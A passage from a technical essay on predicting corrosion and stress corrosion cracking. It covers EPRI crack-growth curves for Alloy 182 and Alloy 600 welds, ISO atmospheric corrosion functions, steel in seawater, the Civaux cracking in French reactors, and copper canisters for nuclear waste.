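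The panel also rejected tests in which less than half of the crack front had moved, the crack had grown less than 0.5 mm on average, or the laboratory had not properly controlled the load and the hydrogen in the water. After screening, 77 of the 144 average growth rates from around the world remained, and these came from 19 welds.

Rules like these tend to remove slow cracks, as the screening did in the industry database that Shack used. In the earlier work on Alloy 600, a main reason for rejecting a test was that the crack had not measurably grown. EPRI checked whether the screening had removed fast cracks, which would be more dangerous. Of the more than 20 results that the panel had rejected for too little growth, only three lay above the final curve. The screening therefore probably raised the curve, which is the safe direction.

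The panel then fitted an equation in which each influence multiplies the growth rate V:

V = α × f(weld) × f(alloy) × f(orientation) × exp[−(Q/R)(1/T − 1/T₀)] × K^β

The exponential is the Arrhenius term, where Q is the activation energy and T₀ is a reference temperature of 325 °C (598 K). The exponent β sets how steeply the growth rate rises with the stress intensity factor K. The alloy factor has one value for Alloy 82 and another for the other two weld metals, and the orientation factor depends on whether the crack runs along or across the columnar grains that form as a weld solidifies. Each weld also has its own factor, shared by all specimens cut from it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so linear regression can find the best-fitting values.

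The regression gave an exponent of 1.6. Cracks grew 2.6 times more slowly in Alloy 82 than in Alloy 182, and half as fast across the columnar grains as along them. The panel had too few data to find a reliable activation energy for the weld metals, so it used the Alloy 600 value of 130 kJ/mol.

### Why the curve sits at the 75th percentile

The weld factors ranged from 0.31 to 2.17, so the fastest weld cracked seven times as fast as the slowest, even after the regression had allowed for alloy, temperature, K and crack direction. EPRI reviewed possible causes, including carbon, impurities, heat treatment and small welding defects, but found no firm correlation with growth rate apart from the difference between alloys. A metallurgist can therefore suggest why a weld cracked quickly but can't calculate its factor beforehand. The panel described the factors with a log-normal distribution, meaning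 that their logarithms follow a normal distribution.

A curve through the middle of this distribution would underestimate growth in half of all welds. The panel chose the 75th percentile instead, where the weld factor is 1.49. It reasoned that welds that start cracks easily also tend to grow them quickly, so the cracks that inspectors find come mostly from the faster half of welds. EPRI interprets the 75th percentile as the mean of that half. (Strictly, it is the median. With the spread of these 19 welds, the mean would be about 15 percent higher.)

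The curve is therefore an estimate for a typical cracked weld, and not an upper bound. Six of the 19 welds cracked faster than it predicts, and the fitted distribution implies that about 3 percent of welds would crack more than twice as fast. With the factor of 1.49 absorbed into the constant, the curve for Alloy 182 at 325 °C, for a crack that runs along the grains, is

V = 1.5 × 10⁻¹² × K^1.6 metres per second

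At a K of 30 MPa√m, K^1.6 is about 231 and the growth rate is 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s, or about 11 mm a year. For Alloy 82, the growth rate is 2.6 times lower, at 4.2 mm a year.

K rises as a crack deepens, so an engineer has to add up the time over the whole path, using stresses that include those left by welding. The table gives the time a crack takes to grow from 2 mm to 20 mm deep in a simple case, with a constant stress of 200 MPa and K = σ√(πa). Except where noted, the metal is Alloy 182 at 325 °C.

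| Case | Time (years) |
|---|---|
| EPRI curve | 1.5 |
| Median weld | 2.3 |
| Fastest Alloy 182 weld tested | 1.0 |
| Slowest Alloy 182 weld tested | 6.0 |
| EPRI curve for Alloy 82 | 3.9 |
| EPRI curve at 285 °C (coolest pipes) | 9.7 |
| EPRI curve at 345 °C (pressurizer) | 0.6 |
| EPRI curve, but the crack was really 5 mm deep at the start | 1.0 |

The calculated time for a crack to grow varies sixfold between individual welds. A 3 mm error in measuring the crack shortens that time by about as much as having the weld with the fastest crack growth in the database.

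The ultrasonic measurements at Ringhals had an uncertainty of 3 mm. Both cracks measured 9 mm deep in 2000. After about 8,000 more hours of operation, one measured 13 mm and the other 16 mm. Adjusted to 325 °C, the growth rates were about 6 and 10 mm a year, while the curve predicts 12 and 13. But given the uncertainty, the first crack may not have grown at all, and the second may have grown about 40 percent faster than the curve predicts. EPRI counts this case as support for the curve, but the measurements are equally consistent with a curve half as high.

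### What theory supplied and what only data supplied

The theory behind the Arrhenius term applies if a single heat-activated step controls crack growth. Specialists still dispute the mechanism in Alloy 600, so they cannot calculate the activation energy and have to estimate it from tests.

The power of K has a weaker basis. EPRI justifies the power law only as a form that researchers often use. The slip-oxidation model also gives a power law, with an exponent of 4n, so 1.6 would correspond to an n of 0.4. But the K⁴ relation in that model was itself fitted to stainless steel data.

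Other groups chose different equations for Alloy 182. Researchers at the French utility EDF and its partners tested nearly 100 specimens, found that K had little effect above 15 MPa√m, and made the rate proportional to (K − 9)^0.1. Ringhals made the rate proportional to roughly the ninth power of K up to 25 MPa√m and constant above that. At a K of 30, the EPRI and EDF equations almost agree, at 10.9 and 9.4 mm a year. At 60, they give 33 and 10 mm a year, and at 15 they give 3.6 and 8.3. For very shallow or very deep cracks, the choice of equation therefore matters more than most of the fitted constants.

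Theory predicts the direction of two other effects but not their size. Cracks in these welds follow high-energy boundaries between bundles of crystals, and those boundaries mostly run along the columnar grains, so cracks should grow faster along the grains than across them. Chromium makes nickel alloys more resistant, so cracks should grow more slowly in Alloy 82, which contains about 20 percent chromium, than in Alloy 182, which contains about 15 percent. The sizes of these effects, factors of 2 and 2.6 respectively, come from the regression. The weld factor has no theoretical basis, although it accounts for more of the variation than either.

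### What the 2018 revision changed

For the revision, EPRI compiled more than 440 data points for Alloy 600 and more than 530 for the weld metals, from 12 laboratories in six countries. It divided a new panel into two groups. People with experience of plant components guided the fitting, while laboratory specialists had to judge how well each test was run, regardless of whether the result looked right. This makes it harder to select data that suit an equation, though many panel members had also worked on the earlier curves.

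Monitoring had improved since the 1990s, so the panel no longer rejected every test with less than 0.5 mm of growth. Instead, the specialists scored these tests from 1 to 5 and removed roughly one in ten. The final dataset had 371 data points for Alloy 600 and 314 for the weld metals.

The analysts estimated each constant for Alloy 600 in three ways, and the table shows the results. They first fitted small data sets separately, each with only one variable changing, and took the median result. They then analysed the same sets together, giving more weight to the larger ones. Finally, they fitted the whole database.

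| Constant | Range across small sets | Median | Sets analysed together | Whole database | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of K | 1.07 to 2.80 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 to 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Activation energy (kJ/mol) | 85 to 163 | 125 | 118 | 119 | 120 |
| Exponent of yield strength | 1.8 to 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 to 3.2 | 3.0 |

The three methods give similar activation energies but different exponents of K. EPRI writes that the whole-database method has more scatter and gives less certain results, yet the panel followed it for the exponent. A crack grows about 9 times as fast at a K of 60 as at a K of 15 if the exponent is 1.6, and 16 times as fast if it is 2.0. The data alone did not determine the exponent, and the panel relied on expert judgement.

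The panel also dropped the K threshold. The 2002 equation for Alloy 600 made growth proportional to (K − 9)^1.16, which meant that a crack with a K below 9 MPa√m would never grow. Newer tests had measured growth at a K of 7, and the panel knew of no theoretical reason for a threshold. Any deep crack must also have grown through low values of K.

Replacing (K − 9)^1.16 with K² changes the predicted growth rate little at moderate K, because the threshold had already made the old curve steep. The two curves are equally steep at a K of about 21. If they agree at a K of 30, they differ by about 6 percent at 20 and about 40 percent at 60. At a K of 10, however, the new form gives almost four times the old rate. The revision therefore matters most for shallow cracks, where the old equation was least conservative.

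The other new term is for the hydrogen dissolved in the water. Cracks grow fastest near the corrosion potential at which nickel and nickel oxide are both stable. The new term is

f(H₂) = 1/P + (1 − 1/P) exp[−½(Δ/c)²]

Here Δ is the distance from that potential in millivolts, P is the ratio of the fastest growth to the slowest, and c is the width of the peak. The Nernst equation relates Δ to the hydrogen concentration, but the bell shape and the values of P and c come from data. For Alloy 600 the panel adopted a P of 3.0 and a c of 31 mV, based on four data sets with 13 points in total. All the points came from one heat at one laboratory, and the separate estimates of P ranged from 1.8 to 5.9.

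Plants keep hydrogen between 25 and 50 cubic centimetres per kilogram of water. Over this range at 325 °C, the term falls from 0.84 to 0.62, so the predicted growth rate falls by only about a quarter. That is one reason adding the term changed the predictions so little.

Adding the hydrogen term changed the meaning of the activation energy. The potential at which nickel and its oxide are both stable shifts with temperature, so heating the water at a fixed hydrogen concentration also changes Δ. In an equation without a hydrogen term, the activation energy therefore includes part of the hydrogen effect. EPRI gives a value of 120 kJ/mol for use with the hydrogen term and 150 kJ/mol without it. The two terms proved hard to separate, and EPRI had to reissue the report with new hydrogen values for the weld metals because the original term had biased the effect of temperature.

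The panel also left yield strength, which bending or forging can raise, out of the disposition curve. In EPRI's full model for Alloy 600, crack growth is proportional to the cube of yield strength. Undeformed metal has a yield strength of about 287 MPa, while a part that cracked at the Palisades plant in Michigan had one of 531 MPa, which would make a crack grow about six times as fast. The panel fitted the curve to metal with yield strengths below 600 MPa, the range it expected in plants, so differences in strength become part of the scatter between heats.

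EPRI concludes that the new disposition equations are generally similar to the old ones. The similarity is good evidence that the fit is stable for these alloys in this kind of water. The test is only partly independent, because about a quarter of the weld data and two-fifths of the Alloy 600 data came from the earlier reports.

### Predicting when a crack will start

All of these equations assume that a crack already exists. *Alloy 182 and Alloy 600 PWSCC Initiation Testing Status 2024* (Toloczko, Zhai and Wang, 2025) describes tests of crack initiation that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran for the NRC. The researchers pulled small bars with a test length of 4 mm, mostly in water at 360 °C, and passed a current through them to detect the first crack. To make cracks start sooner, they cold-forged most of the metal (compressed it at room temperature) and loaded it to its yield stress,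 at which it begins to deform permanently. The table gives their results for Alloy 182.

| Condition | Specimens | Mean (hours) | Standard deviation (hours) | Median (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent cold-forged, at yield stress | 36, from four welds | 1,453 | 1,858 | 736 |
| Same, at 90 percent of yield stress | 12, from two welds | 9,107 | 2,772 | 9,788 |
| 7.5 percent cold-forged, at yield stress | 12, from two welds | 13,843 | 10,334 | 15,444 |
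| 15 percent, at yield stress, slightly less hydrogen | 12, from two welds | 3,346 | 4,683 | 33 |
| 15 percent, at yield stress, slightly more hydrogen | 11, from two welds | 40 | 22 | 30 |

The standard deviation in the first row is larger than the mean, partly because the welds differ. Toloczko and colleagues report that lowering the stress by 10 percent made the same material last about 100 times longer, but the means in the first two rows differ only sixfold. The two welds in the second row must therefore have cracked after roughly 90 hours at full stress, far sooner than the average of the four welds. This suggests that welds of the same alloy can differ by well over a factor of ten in how soon they crack.

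Results for one alloy also did not apply to another. Two heats of Alloy 600 cracked readily even at 80 percent of their yield stress. Forging the metal beforehand shortened the time to cracking much more than stretching it did.

The last two rows show why a growth equation can't replace a model of crack initiation. These tests were run at 7.5 mV below or above the potential where nickel and its oxide are both stable. EPRI's hydrogen term, which has the same form for Alloys 600 and 182, is symmetric about that point, so it predicts equal growth rates on the two sides. Yet the mean time to a crack was 3,346 hours with less hydrogen and 40 hours with more. The medians are almost equal because about half of the specimens cracked within a day and a half in both cases, but some of those with less hydrogen lasted for thousands of hours. An operator who adds hydrogen to slow a growing crack therefore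 can't assume that it will also delay new ones.

At 360 °C, a minority of specimens lasted very long before cracking, but this group shrank as the temperature fell and had vanished at 300 °C. The mean time to a crack was therefore shorter in cooler water, which gives a negative activation energy, although the median and the most common time gave a positive one. Some of the tests are still running, but on the results so far, an engineer who scaled all the initiation times from 360 °C to 300 °C with one Arrhenius factor would predict long-lived welds that did not appear in the tests at 300 °C. The Weibull model that Macdonald's reviewer proposed would have to let the shape of the distribution change with temperature, as well as its scale.

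### Running a plant without an exact prediction

Using the 75th percentile allows for welds that crack moderately fast, but it underestimates growth in the fastest quarter and accounts only for the kinds of variation found in the tests. Inspections partly make up for this, because each new measurement replaces the predicted crack depth with the actual one. An equation used to predict 18 months of growth does not need to be nearly as accurate as one used to predict 40 years.

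In the earlier example, a crack on the EPRI curve takes 1.5 years to grow from 2 mm to 20 mm. In the fastest weld tested, an inspection after one year would just catch the crack before it reached 20 mm. But if the crack in that weld started at 5 mm, it would reach 20 mm in about 0.7 years. Inspectors can also miss a crack. Some welds that attach nozzles to the reactor vessel are shaped in ways that make their interior hard to examine, and the crack at VC Summer was discovered because it leaked.

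Mitigation aims to slow or prevent cracks, but its benefit is often uncertain. One study found that heating welds after manufacture slowed cracks by a factor of two to four. EDF's equation reduces the growth rate of cracks in heated welds by a factor of two, while EPRI applies no reduction because it had too few data. Heating relieves stress at the surface but has little effect deep inside an Alloy 182 weld, so it probably protects better against new cracks than against deep ones.

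Owners can also replace the metal with Alloy 690 and its weld metals, Alloys 52 and 152, which contain about 30 percent chromium. Engineers express the advantage of these alloys as a factor of improvement, which is their time to cracking divided by that of the older alloys, or the older alloys' crack growth rate divided by theirs. *Alloy 690/152(M)/52(M) SCC Initiation Test 5.7-Year Summary Report* (Toloczko, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that held cold-forged specimens of these alloys at their yield stress in water at 360 °C for 5.7 years, or about 50,000 hours. Monitoring detected no crack initiation. Since the median time to cracking for Alloy 182 was 736 hours, the factor for the weld metals would be at least 68 under these conditions.

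One important doubt about this result comes from a crack about 800 µm deep that the researchers found in one of the weld metals. They couldn't tell whether it had formed during welding or during the test, because they had monitored only some of the specimens individually, and not this one. If it formed during the test, the factor of 68 is not a safe minimum for that weld. The Alloy 690 specimens had no comparable crack, but their grain boundaries changed visibly between the fourth year and the end of the test. Toloczko and colleagues still considered them very far from cracking.

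A factor of improvement also depends on the condition of the metal. With 30 percent cold work, cracks in Alloy 690 grow about as fast as cracks in Alloy 600 with no cold work. Grinding can harden a surface to the same degree. The hardened layer is often less than 0.1 mm thick, so a crack that starts there may slow or stop when it reaches the softer metal underneath. The replacement alloys offer a large margin, but careless grinding or bending could use up much of it.

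A disposition curve applies to a crack that someone has found. To estimate how likely a pipe is to break at all, the NRC and EPRI developed xLPR (Extremely Low Probability of Rupture), a computer code that simulates the life of a weld many times. For each run, the code draws uncertain quantities, such as the time until a crack forms and the rate at which it grows, from probability distributions. It then tracks the crack through inspections and leak checks. The share of runs that end in a rupture is the estimated probability. Analysts can use the code to compare safety measures, for example to see whether more frequent inspections would reduce the risk more than better leak detection.

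Such calculations depend on the tails of the distributions, where there are no data. The fastest of the 19 welds cracked only about twice as fast as the median, but the log-normal distribution fitted to them implies that one weld in a million would crack about 17 times as fast as the median. The result also depends on correlations between the inputs. EPRI chose the 75th percentile because welds that crack early also tend to crack fast, and a simulation that drew the starting time and growth rate independently would underestimate the risk. No simulation can assign a probability to a form of cracking that its developers left out, such as the stress corrosion cracks that EDF discovered in stainless steel piping in 2021.

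## Service environments, long extrapolations and failures that were not forecast

An equation for corrosion or crack growth calculates a rate from a set of conditions. Forecasters must supply those conditions, and for a bridge, a reactor or a waste container they include conditions many years ahead. If the conditions are wrong, the forecast will be wrong even if the equation is correct. Specialists may also believe that a material is safe in its environment, so nobody looks for damage or calculates a rate.

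### The corrosion evolutionary path

Macdonald uses the term "corrosion evolutionary path" for the history of conditions that a component goes through. *Mechanism and Predictive/Deterministic Aspects of Corrosion* defines the path in terms of the independent variables that significantly affect how fast damage accumulates. For a crack in sensitised stainless steel in a BWR, these include temperature, corrosion potential, K, the flow and conductivity of the water, the degree of sensitisation and the hardness of the steel. The path also includes the chromium content beside the grain boundaries, because carbides can keep forming slowly at 288 °C, but not the steel's carbon content, which stays fixed.

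If V is the growth rate at given values of these variables, the total damage after a time t is

D(t) = ∫ V(x₁(s), x₂(s), …) ds, from s = 0 to t

where x₁(s), x₂(s) and so on are the values of the variables at time s. Average values are not enough, because V is usually far from linear. Suppose that a crack grows at 0.1 mm a year at the normal corrosion potential and that every 100 mV increases the rate tenfold. If the potential is 200 mV higher for a tenth of the time, the crack grows at 10 mm a year during those periods and at about 1.1 mm a year overall. An engineer who used the average potential, only 20 mV above normal, would calculate 0.16 mm a year. The equation would be right and the answer would be about seven times too low.

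Plants do not record all of these variables. In *The Role of Determinism in the Prediction of Corrosion Damage*, Macdonald writes that, to his knowledge, no nuclear plant regularly monitors the corrosion potential at any point in its coolant circuit. Plants do record the water's conductivity, but at ambient temperature, not reactor temperature. He argues that modelers can calculate both quantities accurately enough. That seems optimistic for a particular component, given that his own team's calculated potentials changed by up to about 100 mV when they removed reactions that had seemed unimportant.

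The future part of the path has to be assumed. Macdonald suggests either assuming that the plant will run as it has recently, or choosing a hypothetical history to test a decision, such as adding hydrogen to the water. The second use is less demanding because some input errors affect both of the histories being compared and partly cancel. They don't cancel this way in a forecast of when a given part will fail.

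### Steel in the open air

Researchers have exposed identical steel panels at many sites and recorded the weather and pollution there, so atmospheric corrosion is a good test of how much these inputs can explain. Chico, de la Fuente and colleagues (2017), in *Annual Atmospheric Corrosion of Carbon Steel Worldwide*, note that metals can corrode tens or hundreds of times faster in some places than in others.

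The international standard ISO 9223 predicts the loss in the first year from four annual averages. For carbon steel, ISO's *Corrosion of metals and alloys* (2012) gives the equation

r = 1.77 P^0.52 exp(0.020 RH + f) + 0.102 S^0.62 exp(0.033 RH + 0.040 T)

where r is the corrosion rate in µm a year, T the temperature in °C and RH the relative humidity in percent. P and S are the amounts of sulphur dioxide and chloride that settle on a surface, in mg per square metre per day. The term f equals 0.150(T − 10) up to 10 °C and −0.054(T − 10) above it. ISO calls this a dose-response function.

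The variables in the equation have a basis in chemistry. Steel corrodes in air only when its surface is wet, and dissolved pollutants make the water more corrosive. Warmth speeds up the reactions but also dries the surface, so f rises with temperature up to 10 °C and falls above it. The exponents and coefficients come from a regression on 128 measurements, with an R² of 0.85. The table shows the function's results for five illustrative sites, all at 75 percent humidity, with the range implied by ISO's stated uncertainty.

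| Site | T (°C) | P | S | Predicted loss in first year (µm) | Range (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inland town | 10 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 20 to 45 |
| Warmer inland town | 20 | 10 | 3 | 21 | 14 to 31 |
| Inland, heavy pollution | 10 | 80 | 3 | 81 | 54 to 122 |
| Coast | 10 | 10 | 300 | 88 | 59 to 133 |
| Warmer coast | 20 | 10 | 300 | 108 | 72 to 162 |

The same 10 °C of warming reduces the predicted loss inland but raises it on the coast, so an engineer judging by temperature alone would get one of the two wrong.

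ISO puts the uncertainty of the calculated corrosion rate at −33 to +50 percent. Averaging the results from three steel panels exposed at the site for a year reduces the uncertainty to 2 percent. ISO explains such ranges in terms of the standard deviation of the logarithm of the rate. If each range covers one standard deviation on either side of the estimate, about a third of sites should fall outside it. The ranges also leave out year-to-year variation, and ISO warns that the function is less accurate for very mild and very severe sites than for moderate ones.

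Most of this uncertainty comes from the function, not from errors in measuring its four inputs. Part of the function's error probably arises because it has no term for rain, dust, nitrogen oxides or shelter from the weather. Corrosion will differ from the prediction at sites where these are unusual.

Comparisons with measurements support this, although the measurements also have problems. In *Prediction of First-Year Corrosion Losses of Carbon Steel and Zinc*, Panchenko and Marshakov (2017) tested the ISO function and three others at sites away from the sea. In a programme covering mainly Europe, some predictions differed from the measured loss by more than 30 percent, and the ISO function's errors were mostly underestimates. In a programme covering Spain, Portugal and Latin America, all four functions were off by much more than 30 percent at many sites.

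Panchenko and Marshakov doubted some of the measurements. Reported corrosion at a few dry sites with clean air was as high as at wetter, more polluted ones, and two to four times as high as at comparable sites whose data they trusted. They suggested that some researchers might have treated their samples differently or confused grams per square metre with micrometres. That confusion would produce a factor of 7.8, which does not fit the discrepancy particularly well. For one site, two published sources gave sulphur dioxide levels that differed by more than a factor of two.

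Chico and colleagues discarded data from three coastal stations in France, Norway and Sweden, where chloride deposition was above 200 mg but the steel had lost only 50 to 100 µm. They considered these values anomalous because, according to the literature, more chloride causes more corrosion. Yet the ISO function gives about 60 µm for 200 mg of chloride and 112 µm for 650 mg, at 10 °C, 75 percent humidity and low sulphur dioxide, so the discarded losses are not obviously too low. They look anomalous partly because Chico and colleagues fitted a straight line, whereas in the ISO function each additional milligram of chloride adds less corrosion.

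### From the first year to the hundredth

Rust slows further corrosion because oxygen and water have to pass through it. If the rate is inversely proportional to the thickness of the layer, so that dD/dt = k/D, the loss D grows as the square root of time. The companion standard ISO 9224, in ISO's *Corrosion of metals and alloys* (2012) series, uses a more general version:

D = r tᵇ

The metal lost after t years is estimated as r·t^b, where r is the loss in the first year. For carbon steel, the average exponent b in a worldwide exposure programme was 0.523, close to the theoretical 0.5. For a cautious estimate, ISO adds two standard deviations and uses 0.575. Steel that loses 30 µm in its first year would lose about 144 µm in 20 years with an exponent of 0.523, and 168 µm with 0.575.

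According to ISO, the equation holds for up to 20 years. At some later point, rust wears away as fast as it forms, and the metal then corrodes at a constant rate. ISO states that there are no experimental data on when this happens and no method of predicting it. As an upper estimate, it suggests assuming that the rate becomes constant at 20 years. Panchenko and Marshakov describe another model in which this happens at 6 years. The table compares the three assumptions for a first-year loss of 30 µm and an exponent of 0.523.

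| Assumption | Loss after 20 years (µm) | After 50 years (µm) | After 100 years (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law throughout | 140 | 230 | 330 |
| Constant rate after 20 years | 140 | 260 | 440 |
| Constant rate after 6 years | 170 | 370 | 700 |

After 20 years, the highest estimate is about 20 percent above the lowest. That difference is well within the uncertainty of the first-year value, so two decades of data from one site could easily be too little to distinguish these models. After a century, the highest estimate is twice the lowest.

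The exponent also varies with the environment. *Marine Atmospheric Corrosion of Carbon Steel* (Alcántara and colleagues, 2017) reports that exponents clearly tend to be higher near the sea. With an exponent of 0.8, the steel in the example would lose 1.2 mm in a century. ISO adds that crevices and surfaces sheltered from rain can corrode significantly faster than the equation predicts.

The whole forecast is proportional to the first-year loss, so an unusual first year distorts all of it. *The Results of 45 Years of Atmospheric Corrosion Study*, on test sites in the Czech Republic, recommends using an average over several recent exposures or a value from a period with fairly typical weather. Pollution can change too, and in the earlier table, reducing sulphur dioxide deposition from 80 to 10 mg lowers the predicted loss from 81 to 30 µm. Many industrial regions have had similar reductions,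 so a forecast made there in the 1970s, even with a perfect equation, would have been much too high, although that error happened to be on the safe side.

### Steel in seawater

The power law has held for about 20 years of exposure in the open air, but it can fail sooner in seawater because a different process takes over. Robert Melchers, an Australian structural engineer, has compiled long-term data on steel in seawater and describes the corrosion loss with a model he calls bi-modal.

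At first, reactions on the bare metal set the corrosion rate. Rust soon covers the surface, within two or three months in temperate seawater, and oxygen has to diffuse through it to reach the metal. The rate then falls, much as it does in air. Eventually so little oxygen gets through that other cathodic reactions take over, and bacteria that live without oxygen can become active under the rust. Corrosion speeds up again, then settles at a roughly steady long-term rate.

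Suppose an engineer measures a steel's corrosion loss for four years and finds that it follows 0.15√t mm, where t is in years. The loss is 0.30 mm after four years, and extrapolating the law gives 0.75 mm after 25. If the corrosion process changes after the fourth year and the steel then loses 0.07 mm a year, the loss after 25 years is about 1.8 mm. The extrapolation would be wrong even though the square-root law fitted the data perfectly and had theoretical support.

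Oxygen supply and temperature have the most influence in the early phase of corrosion, but the nutrients that feed bacteria also matter in the later phases. Few engineers would have measured these nutrients at the start. Melchers has used their effect to explain severe pitting on mooring chains off West Africa and rapid attack on steel piling in harbours just below low tide. Engineers can learn little about these cases from laboratory tests in clean, stirred salt solution, because the tests reproduce only conditions that end within months.

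The bi-modal model is still semi-empirical because its parameters come from field data. Melchers considers the evidence for it overwhelming, but a curve with more parameters will usually fit better than a two-parameter power law. The physical reason for the change of process is therefore a better argument for the model than the quality of its fit. The model is also useful in practice, because engineers can use field observations over one to three years to judge whether bacteria are likely to affect the steel later.

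Field records are often too mixed to settle such questions. Databases of ship corrosion combine vessels that carried different cargoes on different routes, and the standard deviation of the metal loss is often larger than the mean. Corrosion developed differently on each ship, but the databases record only the final loss.

### Alloy 600 and Coriou's warning

In these examples engineers knew that the steel would corrode, but with Alloy 600 many engineers did not believe that the main form of damage would occur.

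In the 1950s, designers of pressurized water reactors wanted a metal for steam generator tubes, which carry hot reactor water and transfer its heat to a second circuit. Stainless steel was prone to stress corrosion cracking in water containing chloride. Alloy 600 resisted chloride well and became the standard choice. In 1959, Henri Coriou and colleagues at the French Atomic Energy Commission reported that highly stressed specimens of the alloy had cracked along their grain boundaries in high-purity water at 350 °C.

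The result was hard to accept because nothing in the water seemed corrosive enough to crack the alloy. Several other laboratories, including one at the alloy's manufacturer, International Nickel, found no cracking in pure water and suspected contamination. The suspicion was reasonable because experiments showed that traces of lead could crack the alloy. Critics also pointed out that Coriou had stressed his specimens far more than designers intended to stress the tubes. Coriou continued his tests through the 1960s and found more cracks, but manufacturers kept building steam generators with Alloy 600.

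Cracks starting on the reactor-water side of the tubes appeared in service in the early 1970s, mainly at tight bends and where manufacturers had expanded the tube to fit the thick plate that holds it. In the 1980s, nozzles on pressurizers began to leak. In 1991, a test at Bugey 3 in France revealed a leak from a nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel, and similar cracks later turned up in many countries. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, boric acid leaking from a cracked nozzle dissolved a cavity through the full thickness of the vessel's low-alloy steel lid. When workers found the cavity in 2002, only the thin stainless steel lining still held the pressure there. Workers had seen boric acid deposits on the lid during earlier shutdowns but had not removed all of them.

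The delay between the laboratory result and the failures made the dispute difficult to resolve. Suppose a specimen cracks after three months at 350 °C, the activation energy is 180 kJ/mol, and the time to cracking varies as the inverse fourth power of the stress. (These are typical assumptions for this alloy, although the tests on Alloy 182 described earlier show that such scaling can give wrong predictions.) At 320 °C and the same stress, cracking would take about a year and a half. At 320 °C and half the stress, it would take 23 years. Most of the metal in a plant could therefore last for decades without cracking, while a few spots with high stresses from manufacture cracked early. A laboratory that stopped a test after a few weeks, or used a lower stress, would have found no cracks.

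Coriou had tested roughly the right water chemistry, although much of the argument was about it. Designers had instead underestimated the loading, because bending, expanding and welding leave stresses that do not appear in a calculation based on pressure and temperature. The condition of the material mattered too, since cold work and heat treatment strongly affect how soon the alloy cracks. At Davis-Besse, inspection was also at fault.

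Coriou had no agreed mechanism, and specialists still lack one. From an empirical result, he correctly warned what would happen, though he could not say when. His critics had a plausible chemical explanation for why his result might not apply to a reactor. The case is therefore evidence against dismissing an observed failure because theory does not explain it, but not against mechanistic models of crack growth such as the coupled environment fracture model, which came decades later.

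### The cracks at Civaux

In autumn 2021, EDF, which runs all of France's nuclear plants, carried out a scheduled ten-year inspection of Civaux 1, one of its four newest and largest reactors at the time. Ultrasonic testing found signs of cracks near welds in the safety injection piping, which would carry cooling water into the reactor in an emergency. EDF cut out sections of pipe, and laboratory examination showed SCC.

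Neither the company nor its regulator had expected this. The pipes were made of a low-carbon stainless steel, similar to type 316L, that resists sensitisation and had a very good record in PWR water. EDF inspected these welds for thermal fatigue (cracking caused by repeated heating and cooling) but had no programme to look for SCC there.

In December 2021 EDF shut down Civaux 2 and the two reactors of the same design at Chooz. It soon found the same damage at Penly 1, which belongs to an older and more numerous design. By the spring of 2022, 12 of France's 56 reactors were offline because of confirmed or suspected SCC. EDF's nuclear output in France fell from 361 TWh in 2021 to 279 TWh in 2022, partly because of these outages and partly because of other maintenance.

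EDF's investigation pointed first to the layout of the pipes. In the affected designs, hot water from the main circuit can lie above cooler, stagnant water in long horizontal sections, and the uneven expansion bends the pipe. Welding had also hardened the metal beside the joints and left stresses in it. The oldest French reactors, which have a different pipe layout, were little affected. EDF therefore concentrated on the four newest reactors and 12 of the 1,300 MW reactors, and began replacing the most sensitive lines. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, judged this strategy appropriate in July 2022.

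The explanation accounted well for the cracks found until then, but it was incomplete. In early 2023, laboratory examination of a pipe from Penly 1 revealed a crack 155 mm long and up to 23 mm deep in a wall 27 mm thick. Because of the line's layout, EDF had not considered it sensitive. Workers had repaired the weld there twice during construction, which probably left higher stresses than in a normal weld. ASN rated the event at level 2 on the seven-level international scale and asked EDF to revise its strategy. EDF then gave priority to inspecting repaired welds.

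In June 2025, after the replacements, EDF reported new signs of SCC in piping at Civaux 2. The regulator by then was ASNR, formed that January when ASN merged with the state's technical institute for nuclear safety.

Here too, the main missing factor was loading, first from the layered water and then from the weld repairs. The hardened metal beside the welds, where the cracks grew, also contributed. Investigators did not identify unusual water chemistry as the main cause. The scope of inspection explains why the cracks went undetected for so long, and why the first round of checks at Penly missed the deepest one. A disposition curve would not have helped until someone had found a crack.

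The repair records for Penly had existed since construction. An analyst could in principle have used them to flag the weld, but only after deciding that SCC was possible in this steel and that repairs mattered. The records contained part of what Macdonald calls the path, but nobody had identified it as a variable.

### Containers for nuclear waste

When a corrosion forecast for a plant is wrong, inspectors may find the damage. A container of spent nuclear fuel sealed deep underground must last 100,000 years or more, and nobody plans to inspect it for most of that time.

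Macdonald uses a prediction factor to describe how far he claims deterministic models can extrapolate. The factor is the length of the forecast divided by the length of the calibration record. *Mechanism and Predictive/Deterministic Aspects of Corrosion* states that waste containers require a factor above 100,000, and that researchers are already using deterministic models for this purpose. With ten years of data, a factor of 100,000 means a forecast of a million years.

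The need to extrapolate this far is not evidence that any model can do it, and nobody can wait to check. The extrapolation factor, which is the predicted period divided by the test period, is also a crude measure of how reliable a prediction is. ISO 9224 uses an essentially empirical equation to predict 20 years of corrosion from a one-year test, which is twice Macdonald's usual limit for such models. It can do so because the equation's exponent comes from longer exposures elsewhere. Reliability depends more on whether the process that controls the rate will stay the same, and whether something other than a fitted constant limits the damage.

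Sweden's design for spent fuel relies on such a limit. The Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company, SKB, plans to seal the fuel in canisters with a copper shell 5 cm thick, surround each one with bentonite clay and bury it about 500 m down in granite at Forsmark. Once the oxygen left from construction has gone, the main threat is sulphide in the groundwater, which reacts with copper:

2Cu + HS⁻ + H⁺ → Cu₂S + H₂

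Each sulphide ion can consume only two copper atoms, so the supply of sulphide limits the damage. Suppose the water contains 10⁻⁵ mol of sulphide per litre, and the sulphide has to diffuse through 35 cm of clay with an effective diffusion coefficient of 10⁻¹¹ m²/s. The average loss of copper is then about 0.13 mm in a million years, however fast the reaction is. Even with 100 times as much sulphide, the loss would be about 13 mm.

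This calculation is the strongest support for Macdonald's view. It relies mostly on conservation of mass and needs no exchange currents or corrosion tests. But it assumes that the clay stays in place and that the copper corrodes evenly. Over 100,000 years Sweden can expect ice ages, and dilute meltwater might wash clay away from some canisters. Flowing water would then bring sulphide straight to the copper. The uncertainty therefore shifts from the corrosion rate to how the groundwater will change, which is again the evolutionary path.

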